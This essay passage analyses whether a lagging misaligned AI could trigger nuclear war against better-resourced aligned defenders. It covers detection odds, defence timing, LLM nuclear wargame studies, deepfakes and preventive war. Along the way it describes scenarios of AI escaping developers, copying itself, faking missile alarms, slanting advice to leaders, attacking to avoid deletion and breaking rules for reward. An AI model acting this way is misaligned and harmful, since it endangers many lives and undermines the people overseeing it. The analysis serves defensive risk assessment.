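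Barak similarly argues that the danger from a misaligned AI depends on its relative power, and he doesn't accept that it becomes fatal at some fixed level of intelligence. He says North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons, but today it is a poor and isolated state. He imagines dividing the world's computing power among attackers, defenders and people with neutral aims. If the defenders have a large enough advantage, better AI for everyone needn't change the outcome.

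North Korea isn't an entirely reassuring example, though. Barak says it has more than 50 nuclear weapons, and it would be rash to assume that weakness alone keeps it from using them. Fear of retaliation must be a large part of the reason, and an AI might not share that fear.

Barak also expects the difficulty of an attack to grow faster than its size. Killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack, for example, is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. This is often true, but nuclear war is an exception. If an AI persuades a government that it is under attack, the government decides how many missiles to fire, and a launch of several hundred takes no more effort from the AI than a launch of one.

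He also expects aligned AIs to discover dangerous technologies before misaligned ones do, giving people time to prepare. This would help against a new weapon, but nuclear missiles have existed for more than half a century. Against them, the aligned AIs' lead would be useful for finding flaws in warning systems before misaligned AIs do.

### Would the leader have more resources?

*AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs of roughly human ability could still be dangerous, because they might outnumber people and control more resources if they worked together. Those advantages would help the aligned AI at least as much as a misaligned one two years behind. The aligned AI's owners can run as many copies as their computers can handle, and a government or large company probably has more computers than an AI in hiding.

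A lead in AI might also turn into a lead in industry. The leader's AI could run mines, factories and robots that build more of themselves, so a latecomer with equally good technology would still have far less of everything. How much this matters depends on the speed of growth. In two years, the leader's output would grow to 256 times its original size if it doubled every three months, but by only about 15 per cent if it doubled every ten years.

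A weak AGI would have to start with existing factories and power stations, so growth in the first two years would probably be much closer to the slow case. People would also have to permit rapid growth, and many would find an industrial base that outgrew their own country frightening, whatever its owners said about alignment.

Most people also want to use their resources for things besides safety. Christiano considers a misaligned AI that has 1 per cent of the resources and devotes them all to gaining influence, while people devote a tenth of theirs. The AI then makes about 9 per cent of the total effort. People still have a big advantage, but it is about 10 to 1 rather than 99 to 1. The share of people's resources that goes to nuclear safety may be even smaller than a tenth, because a company with the world's best AI might use nearly all of it to write software for paying customers.

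### Is destroying easier than protecting?

A misaligned latecomer might still win because the aligned leader would have to stop every unsafe AI, and failing once would be enough to lose. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that aligning a single AI isn't enough, because somebody could build an unsafe one later.

An attacker can choose any one of the many weak points a defender has to protect. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) call this the "many-to-one" problem in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*. They judge that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security, and that the balance in physical defence depends on the circumstances. These ratings are weak evidence because they are speculative and the essay was written with help from AI.

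For nuclear war, though, the premise looks stronger than usual. Governments have already built the missiles and keep some of them ready to fire, so the AI doesn't have to build anything destructive.

The reply is that stopping a false alarm is also a small task. Officers only have to doubt the alarm until they have checked it, which is easier than shooting down a warhead or repairing a city. The right decision is to do nothing, and no weapon prevents them from making it.

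Defenders also gain from watching for intruders instead of relying on keeping them out. Barak points out that someone who wants forbidden help from an AI needs to get past its refusals only once, but has to avoid detection with every request. The same reasoning applies to an attack on a network. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, like the one in AISI's simulation, and each step has an independent 10 per cent chance of alerting the defenders. The attacker then completes all 32 steps unnoticed about 3 per cent of the time. If the chance of an alert falls to 1 per cent per step, that figure rises to 72 per cent.

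Detection is therefore a good use for a two-year lead. Some of the evidence that makes attackers look strong comes from tests that leave it out. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an AI that succeeds there hasn't shown that it could hide from a more capable AI. But somebody still has to act on an alert in time, and a warning centre may have only minutes during a crisis.

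### Is one gap enough?

Barten and Martin propose a "single domain theorem", under which the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in one domain and that win is enough for a takeover. For example, excellent protection against engineered viruses doesn't help if an AI can take over by controlling weapons.

This is true almost by definition, though it isn't a theorem in the mathematical sense, and the only difficulty is deciding what counts as "sufficient". In their example, an AI escapes from its developer, persuades a person to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do so again. Any of these four steps can fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of success, the whole sequence works about 6 per cent of the time.

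But the attacker may have other routes. With ten independent routes like this one, the chance that at least one works is about 48 per cent. If the defenders halve the chance of success at every step, from 50 to 25 per cent, that falls to about 4 per cent. This seems the best answer to the claim that the attacker needs only one gap. The defenders don't have to make any step impossible, because moderate improvements at several steps multiply.

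But the improvements have to cover every route an attacker could use, and defenders spend most of their time on the routes they have thought of. Two years of work on the computers that carry American radar data would not protect another country's unguarded procedure for passing on launch notices.

Barten and Martin illustrate layered defence with an invented logistics AI called LogiCore-7. It passes its alignment tests, then quietly copies itself and breaks into warehouse control systems. Other tools detect its unusual network traffic and its use of computing power, and people disconnect it before it can do much harm. The story shows how one layer can catch what another misses, but it isn't evidence that the layers would work, because Barten and Martin also decided when the AI would be detected.

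### The aligned AI follows rules

A misaligned AI can steal money, break into computers and deceive whoever is useful to it. An aligned AI shouldn't do any of these things without permission, which its owners may not have the legal power to give.

Barten and Martin work through five roles that a defensive AI might have:

- A security company can protect its clients' computers but has few rights outside them.
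- A police force has wider powers, but mostly inside its own country and after somebody has broken the law.
- An army can act abroad, but its actions may count as acts of war.
- A security service can act in secret, with the same risk if another country finds out.
- A sovereign AI, acting as a government or as its closest adviser, can do whatever the constitution allows, though citizens might not accept it.

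A defensive AI may have to wait while a misaligned one gathers resources, especially if the misaligned AI hasn't yet done anything illegal. The misaligned AI's owner might also refuse to let a rival company's AI switch it off, because they want it to take over or don't believe that it could.

Barten and Martin acknowledge that staying within the law also helps a defensive AI, which can get money, staff and cooperation from the authorities without having to hide. Legal limits are also less of a problem when defending nuclear systems than when stopping a slow economic takeover, because nobody has a lawful reason to tamper with a missile warning network, and a government that caught an AI doing so could lawfully stop it.

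But the government would have that right only on its own networks. Suppose an American AI finds a dangerous flaw in Russia's warning system. It can't lawfully repair the flaw, and breaking in to do so might look to Russian officers like the start of an American attack. The most it can safely do is persuade American officials to tell their Russian counterparts, who may not believe them. A misaligned AI could exploit the same flaw without any of these difficulties.

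Obedience can also cause trouble for the side using the AI. Barak wants AI to comply with detailed rules and to appeal to higher principles only where the rules are unclear. He accepts that this rules out an AI Stanislav Petrov that would overrule its chain of command for moral reasons, but thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile because people can change the rules and decide when to break them. In early warning, the loss needn't be very large, because the rules can require an AI to report its doubts about an alarm to every command post. This would do much of what Petrov did without letting the AI overrule anyone.

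Wei Dai, who has long written about AI alignment, raised a harder problem in the discussion of Christiano's essay. An aligned AI that respects its users' wishes will also act on their mistakes, and they may fail to understand a subtle strategy that a misaligned AI is using. Christiano replied that people could give the AI broad instructions, such as to gain influence for them to use later. That answer works better for running a company than for defending warning systems. A defence ministry is unlikely to tell an AI to protect its missiles however it sees fit, and people would have good reason to worry if it did.

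### Threats and recklessness

Nuclear deterrence depends on leaders who don't want their people to die. A misaligned AI may be indifferent to human deaths, so it could make threats that an aligned AI couldn't. In Christiano's example, agents with 1 per cent of the world's resources threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. Those who hold the other 99 per cent can't respond with the same threat, because they would be threatening to destroy what they care about. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this is, but can imagine it being a big problem.

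The misaligned AI also has weaknesses. Christiano notes that AI depends on complicated infrastructure much as humans depend on ecosystems, and it isn't obvious which is the greater liability. A nuclear war would destroy much of that infrastructure, so a threat to start one is less credible from an AI that wants to keep running than from one that simply wants the destruction.

Making a threat would also reveal the latecomer to governments that have more capable AI, and it would have to convince them that it could really cause a launch. They could then cut off its computers, disconnect some of their own networks and warn one another to distrust sudden alarms. An AI that wanted a war would probably do better to stay silent.

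Being behind might make a misaligned AI more dangerous. Barten and Martin argue that an AI that expects its developer to delete it may prefer a small chance of success to none. They also cite Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, for the point that a model due for replacement within months might have to act as soon as it has any chance. An AI two years behind has a similar reason to act quickly if it expects the leader's defences to keep improving, because waiting would reduce its chances.

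A hurried attack is more likely to fail, and a failure would show people what to prepare for. Developers could also weaken the AI's motive to attack by storing old models instead of deleting them, though this would help only if the AI cared about its own survival and believed it would be kept. But a failed attempt to cause a nuclear catastrophe can still trigger an alarm during a crisis, so the attempt that first warns people could also do serious harm.

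### The leader may be in the wrong place

An aligned AI can't protect a network it can't access. The best AI might belong to an American company, while the easiest warning system to fool belongs to Russia, China, Pakistan or North Korea. Those governments are unlikely to share their secrets with an American AI, however far ahead it is.

Open models offer a partial answer. A government can run one on its own computers without sending any data abroad, and AISI's measurements put the best of them 4 to 7 months behind the leading models in cyber ability. If the misaligned AI were two years behind the leader and an open model half a year behind, a country using the open model would still be a year and a half ahead of the misaligned AI. But other people could misuse the open model, and a misaligned AI could test its own copy to learn how the defender's model behaves.

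The better AI isn't always on the defending side. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model, to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article thinks he overstates this, because a criminal gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. A nuclear command centre has a far bigger budget than a hospital, but is probably no quicker to change its software.

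### The timing test

A lead protects people through a particular defence only if they can design and field that defence before the lead runs out. Let D be the design time, F the fielding time and L the lead, all in years. The condition is:

D + F < L

The condition applies at every moment, not just at a single date. The newest defence in service at any moment comes from work that began D + F years earlier, while the misaligned AI is as capable as the leader was L years earlier. The AI that designed the defence was therefore more capable than the attacker is now if D + F is shorter than L, and less capable if D + F is longer.

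If an orbital defence takes one year to design and four to field, a system that enters service in 2032 would be based on design work that began in 2027. In 2032, a misaligned AI two years behind the leader would have the ability the leader had in 2030, making it three years more advanced than the AI that began the design.

The times in this table are rough judgements based on existing programmes, and faster AI could shorten some of them.

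| Defence | Design and fielding time | With a two-year lead | With a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to known software flaws | Weeks to months | Passes | Passes if the owner acts quickly |
| New checking procedures and exercises with fake alarms | Months | Passes | Might pass |
| A verified core for a warning centre's software | One to four years | Might pass | Fails |
| Small warning satellites that use existing designs | About two and a half years or more | Narrowly fails | Fails |
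| A constellation of orbital interceptors | More than four years | Fails | Fails |

If design took six months, the constellation's builders would have to field it in a year and a half to finish within the two-year lead. That would cut a four-year fielding time by more than 60 per cent, and current plans allow roughly four years before production begins.

Software can fail the test too, as Barak's example of MD5 shows. MD5 is a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Experts knew of weaknesses in it by 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it as late as 2020. The replacement had been available for years, but the systems' owners hadn't installed it, so a two-year lead would have been useless to them.

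Publishing a repair can also reveal the flaw that the leader has found. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The attacks covered six releases of the browser and cost about $1,000 each. Once the leader's repair is public, the two-year lead on that flaw is gone, and defenders have to install the fix before the attacker finishes studying it. Armed forces can avoid part of this problem by repairing their private software in secret, but they also use commercial programs whose fixes are public.

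The test leaves out the time the attacker needs. A misaligned AI that has just reached the aligned AI's earlier ability may still take months to get into a network and learn how it works, which gives defenders extra time. People can also start work on defences before the aligned AI arrives. If a satellite programme is already halfway to its first launch, only the remaining half has to fit within the lead.

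A defence that fails the test can still be useful. An old radar can still help show that a satellite warning is false, and a sound mathematical proof stays valid even when a cleverer AI examines it. Failing means only that the lead doesn't give the defence an advantage, so it has to work for some other reason. A missile shield would need a favourable cost ratio, which is unlikely against a large attacker.

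With a two-year lead, an aligned AI could help most with software, procedures and training, which are the defences that matter most against a faked attack. With a lead of only about six months, like the gaps testers measure today, even some of these defences would arrive late.

### Two ways to win

A misaligned AI two years behind could win by taking control of the world, or it could cause a catastrophe without controlling anything afterwards. The aligned AI's two-year lead protects people much better against a takeover than against a catastrophe of this kind.

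To take control, a misaligned AI has to gain resources, hold on to them and keep defeating opponents that have better AI. Barten and Martin describe a slow version in which an AI works its way into the economy and perhaps the armed forces, gains control of factories and strikes when ready. This gives the leading aligned AI plenty of time to notice, and aligned AIs may already hold many of the positions the misaligned one needs. Nuclear war would be a poor way for a weak AGI to take control, because the leading aligned AI would probably have more surviving computers and people on its side.

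Barten and Martin also describe a quicker "blitz", in which an AI with roughly human planning ability attacks existing infrastructure or weapon systems. It might try to create chaos and survive in the confusion. The nuclear-catastrophe scenario resembles this version. Seth Herd, an AI safety writer commenting on their essay, thinks their defences could work against AGI but not against a superintelligence, so they would improve safety for months or years. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest risk, and recommends Steven Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* on the subject.

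A misaligned AI two years behind could cause a nuclear catastrophe without defeating the aligned one. It would only have to deceive one government once, or help a crisis escalate, and it could choose a country that the aligned AI isn't protecting. An aligned AI can still make this much less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that misaligned AIs would otherwise have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a nuclear war. Over 20 years, the chance would be about 18 per cent. If better warning software and procedures cut the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the 20-year chance would fall to about 2 per cent.

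A reduction of that size would be worth a great deal of effort, even though it wouldn't guarantee safety. Barak argues that humanity can survive a misaligned superintelligence if aligned ones outmatch it, but he says it could still do massive harm. A war that killed a hundred million people and left the aligned AI's owners in charge would be consistent with his claims.

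## Could AI bring about nuclear war without defeating any defence?

A government can start a nuclear war even if its satellites and radars work and nobody has hacked anything. AI could make such a war more likely by giving leaders bad advice, by deceiving them or their voters with fabricated videos and documents, or by advancing so fast that one country attacks another to avoid falling behind. Better sensors and interceptors would do little about these dangers.

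### What AI does in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score that the models couldn't see. The first use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, scored 450.

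The best-known result is a figure of 95 per cent, but published accounts disagree about what it measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of them. Payne's paper gives 95 per cent for both measures. Both can be right, since each would be 20 games out of 21.

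The figure for use may still be too high. Payne counts any action that scores 450 or more as tactical use, but "Strategic Nuclear Threat" scores 850 and "Final Nuclear Warning" scores 950. A model that threatened the enemy's homeland without using battlefield nuclear weapons would apparently count as having used them.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear action with a more extreme one.

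The rules also rewarded aggression. Whichever side chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. No model ever picked any of the eight options for making concessions, but a model that did would have lost ground automatically. One of the two leaders was also written to have a high tolerance for risk. Payne acknowledges that the setting is artificial and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

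The effect of deadlines seems more important than the 95 per cent figure. GPT-5.2 reached a score of 450 in only 17 per cent of games without a deadline, but in every game with a final turn, after which a losing side could not recover. The deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne can't be sure that the deadline caused the difference. But a safety test that gives a model plenty of time could miss how it behaves when time runs out.

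*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method and got less escalatory results. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked what a particular country should do. In the escalation scenarios, the model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

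Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It reached Payne's threshold for tactical use at some point in 64 per cent of the games it played as a leader, but rarely recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. Part of the gap arises because a game offers more chances to use nuclear weapons. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using them on each move would have about a 28 per cent chance of using them at least once in 16 moves. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring rules, the invented personalities and a rival that kept escalating.

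### Does simulated play predict real decisions?

We can't tell from either study how often an AI adviser would push a real government towards nuclear war. Models may treat a fictional crisis as a game, and a multiple-choice question doesn't let them ask for more information or telephone an ally. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so we don't know whether experts would have recommended nuclear threats more or less often than GLM did. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) report a separate wargame between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and say they don't know why AI players escalate.

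The inconsistency of the answers is harder to dismiss. The answer was the same in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who already favours a nuclear threat could therefore keep asking until the model recommended one. If it recommends a threat one time in five, asking five times gives a 67 per cent chance of at least one such answer.

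The advice also depended on which country was asking. Averaged across the models, 31 per cent of recommendations for North Korea were nuclear, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. This may reflect real differences in strategy, but it suggests that two governments could ask the same model about the same crisis and get advice that makes it harder for them to agree.

In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but adds that models already help to shape what human strategists discuss. A president who would never consult a chatbot about nuclear war may still read an intelligence summary an analyst wrote with one, and choose from options another model helped to draft. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry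 that present systems could overload leaders with information and amplify their blind spots during a crisis.

A misaligned adviser could do the same thing on purpose. It might leave a conciliatory option off the list, or overstate the evidence that a rival was preparing to attack. Officers can compare a suspicious satellite report with radar, but no instrument measures a foreign leader's intentions, so slanted advice could look like an ordinary mistake.

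Still, the AI would have to persuade several people who have other sources of information and don't want to die. Bad advice seems a much less reliable way to start a war than a convincing false alarm, but an AI could give it without any more access to military networks than its normal job requires. Governments could reduce the danger by having people write some assessments without AI, and by having people who hold the opposite view check the options before a leader sees them.

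### Fabricated media in a crisis

A deepfake is a fabricated recording or image, usually made with AI, that appears to show a real person or event. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security scholar, warned in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2025 about what such deceptions could do in a nuclear crisis. Some earlier incidents, not all of which involved AI, give an idea of how this might happen:

- In December 2016 a fake news story claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too.
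- In September 2017 American military families in South Korea received fake messages ordering them to evacuate. North Korea could have taken a real evacuation as a sign that the United States was about to attack.
- In March 2022 hackers put a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian news site, in which he appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender.
- In June 2023 hacked Russian stations broadcast a fake address in which Vladimir Putin seemed to declare martial law near the Ukrainian border.

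None of these fakes changed the course of a war, and officials exposed them quickly. Asif's reply is the most worrying, because a senior minister of a nuclear power made a real threat in response to a fake one, and the forgers needed only a website. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) adds that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and shared them. It gives no case where this affected a military decision, and a politician who shares an image may not believe it.

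A fake video is unlikely to cause a nuclear launch by itself, because it can't make a missile appear on radar. But it could help create a crisis in which someone later misreads the radar. A fabricated atrocity, or a fake recording of a foreign general ordering an attack, might lead a government to mobilise its forces. Public anger could also pressure a leader to respond to a recording they know is false but can't quickly disprove.

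Deepfakes also make it easier to doubt genuine messages. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow radio broadcast Nikita Khrushchev's agreement to remove his missiles, because a broadcast would reach Washington faster than a diplomatic cable. Today, both sides might lose several hours working out whether a similar broadcast was real.

A weak AGI could do all this far more easily than it could break into early-warning systems. It could produce fakes in any language, post them from thousands of accounts and adapt them as people raised doubts. But it would have little control over what followed, since most fakes fail and most crises end without war.

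Some protections are cheap and quick to set up. Governments can keep direct telephone lines open and digitally sign official messages so that recipients can check who sent them. Signatures would expose a fake presidential address, but not a fake atrocity video attributed to a bystander.

### War to stop a rival's AI

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt starts by asking why wars happen, since they are so wasteful that both sides should prefer a deal that gives them roughly what they would have got by fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argues that governments may fight because they can't trust each other to keep such a deal, or because private information makes each overestimate its chances of winning.

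Fast AI progress could make both problems worse. A country about to gain an overwhelming advantage can promise not to abuse it, but nobody could punish that country later for breaking the promise, so its rival may decide that now is the last good time to fight. Each government will also know less about the other's strength if secret research can change the balance in months. Cotton-Barratt suggests that rapid AI progress might be as likely to cut the yearly risk of nuclear war to a tenth as to multiply it by ten. The average of those two outcomes is about five times the present risk.

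The case for a preventive attack depends heavily on whether a government thinks it can keep the attack small. Suppose it sees a 30 per cent chance that a rival's AI project will let the rival dominate it, and a 50 per cent chance that an attack would stop the project. Attacking would then cut the chance of domination by 15 percentage points. If the attack were certain to cause a nuclear war, it would make sense only if the government thought domination nearly seven times as bad as the war. But if the government puts the chance of nuclear war at 5 per cent, the attack looks worthwhile even if domination is only about a third as bad as the war. The main danger therefore comes from leaders who are confident that they can bomb a data centre without starting a wider conflict.

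In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using this danger as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No country would make a bid for AI dominance, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by attacking data centres or their power supply. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

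In their reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) point out a serious weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A government knows when nuclear weapons have hit it, and can be confident that its own would do terrible damage in return. But it may have no idea how close a rival is to an AI breakthrough, and sabotage might delay the rival by only a few weeks. The government would then have to attack again, perhaps more openly, after the rival had had time to prepare a response.

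Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing to build AGI makes nuclear war more likely. They doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If leaders shared that doubt, they would have much less reason to launch a preventive attack. The two favour cooperation, possibly supplemented by carefully designed deterrence.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several reasons to doubt that governments would go to war over AI. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly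 and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

It is becoming harder to count on officials ignoring superintelligence. America's National Security Strategy already says AI "will decide the future", according to AI Frontiers. A misaligned AI could exploit such beliefs by exaggerating its abilities or leaking false evidence of a rival's breakthrough. Rendall and colleagues also repeat a suggestion by Lukas Gloor, a researcher on long-term risks, that an AI might send its code to foreign governments and offer to help them dominate the world. Even if the offer failed, it could frighten any government that found out about it.

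### Are people the likelier cause?

AI Frontiers argues that AI won't start a nuclear war but is making people more likely to start one. Political leaders guard their power and are unlikely to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear targets also tend to be large, fixed and chosen in advance, so AI helps militaries much less there than in conventional fighting. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will stay in control.

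This is a good case against the idea that governments will soon let AI launch nuclear weapons. It is a weaker case against the risk from AI that influences people, and AI Frontiers itself predicts that AI will do harm that way, by intensifying arms races, encouraging miscalculation and shortening the time for decisions. In the 1950s American politicians believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", although the Soviet Union was ahead in neither. Governments could easily make the same mistake about AI, because the spy satellites they use to count missiles can't be used to measure a model's capabilities.

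The argument about decision time is less convincing. AI Frontiers says that hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre on their way to the target, cut a leader's decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. But these weapons usually take off on ordinary rockets, so infrared satellites can still see the launch. The country under attack loses early radar confirmation, which is a real loss, but it still gets the satellite warning.

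An AI and a person could both be causes of the same nuclear war. For example, a misaligned AI could give a president slanted briefings for weeks, leading the president to order a launch. Keeping a human in charge of the launch decision wouldn't prevent this.

### Would a misaligned AI want nuclear war?

Most misaligned AIs would probably prefer to avoid a nuclear war, because it would destroy things they need. For example, a data centre's backup generators usually have fuel for only a few days.

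Chips wear out too. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a cluster of 16,384 chips had about 220 faults in its processors and their memory in 54 days, equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips each year. If every fault were permanent and nobody replaced anything, half the chips would be gone in a little over seven years. Many faults need only a restart or a repair, but somebody has to do the repairs, and new chips come from factories in a few countries that a large war might well reach. For a weak AGI without a robot workforce, losing electricity would be a more urgent problem than losing chips.

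An AI might still try to start a war if a person gave it that aim. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, believed that a world-ending war was coming. A similar group with a copy of an open model could try to make it work towards such a war, and the AI might do so even if the war would destroy it.

Short-sighted aims could have the same effect. Rendall and colleagues point to evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get reward, the score that training teaches them to maximise. An AI that cares only about finishing a task by Friday has no reason to worry about its power supply a month later. If its task is to win a border conflict, it might treat nuclear escalation as another way to win.

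Fear of shutdown is a less persuasive motive. Rendall and colleagues warn that people and AI might each have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. But nuclear war would be a poor first strike for a weak AGI, since it would threaten the AI's own computers as well as the people who might switch them off. Copying itself to computers in a country that nobody is likely to bomb would usually be safer, and would give it less reason to start a war.

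An AI's most plausible motive may be to cause a crisis rather than a war. Two governments close to war have less attention for an AI that is copying itself or stealing money, and are less likely to cooperate against it. The AI might believe it could stop the crisis in time. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 chose limited strikes on military targets, which it called "controlled", but the game's accident rule turned them into all-out nuclear war.

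### How many people would die?

A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people with blast, fire and radiation, and billions more through hunger. The hunger would come from nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere, blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated the effects in *Nature Food* in 2022, with hunger figures that run to the end of the second year after the war.

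| War in the model | Smoke (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | Deaths from hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| Russia against the United States and its allies, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These estimates depend on pessimistic assumptions. Xia and colleagues assume that all international trade in food stops. The largest war modelled uses about 40 per cent more warheads than New START allowed Russia and the United States to deploy between them. The smoke estimate also depends on many of those warheads hitting places that burn well, and an attack aimed mainly at missile silos in open country would start fewer city fires.

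Scientists also disagree about how high the smoke would rise. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause lasting cooling. Robock and other critics replied that the simulated city had too little in it to burn. Until better fire models settle this, estimates of deaths from hunger in the smaller wars could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Even without a nuclear winter, the direct deaths would make any of these wars a catastrophe.

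### Would it cause extinction?

The worst case that Xia and colleagues modelled falls short of extinction. About 5.7 billion people die out of a population of 6.7 billion, leaving roughly a billion alive. Australia and New Zealand are far from the likely targets and could still grow enough food for their own people.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines nuclear war as one way AI might try to kill everyone. It finds that even a war using all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and widely scattered, and the fires would produce less soot than the asteroid impact that probably killed the dinosaurs. The researchers couldn't rule out AI causing extinction in some way, but they thought an AI would need to have that goal, gain control of important physical systems, get people to help unwittingly,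 and keep running after humans were gone.

A weak AGI would have particular trouble with that last condition. To turn a nuclear war into extinction, it would have to find and kill survivors all over the world, using only the computers, power stations and machines that still worked after the war. An AI that could do that would be much more capable than the one in the nuclear-catastrophe scenario, and might not need nuclear weapons.

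Cotton-Barratt also expects most people to survive a nuclear war, though he gives no figures. He doubts that the world would lose most of its technology, and he thinks the surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile, with stronger reasons to rush towards powerful AI and less patience for safety. If he is right, the survivors would face the danger of misaligned AI again and be worse at dealing with it.
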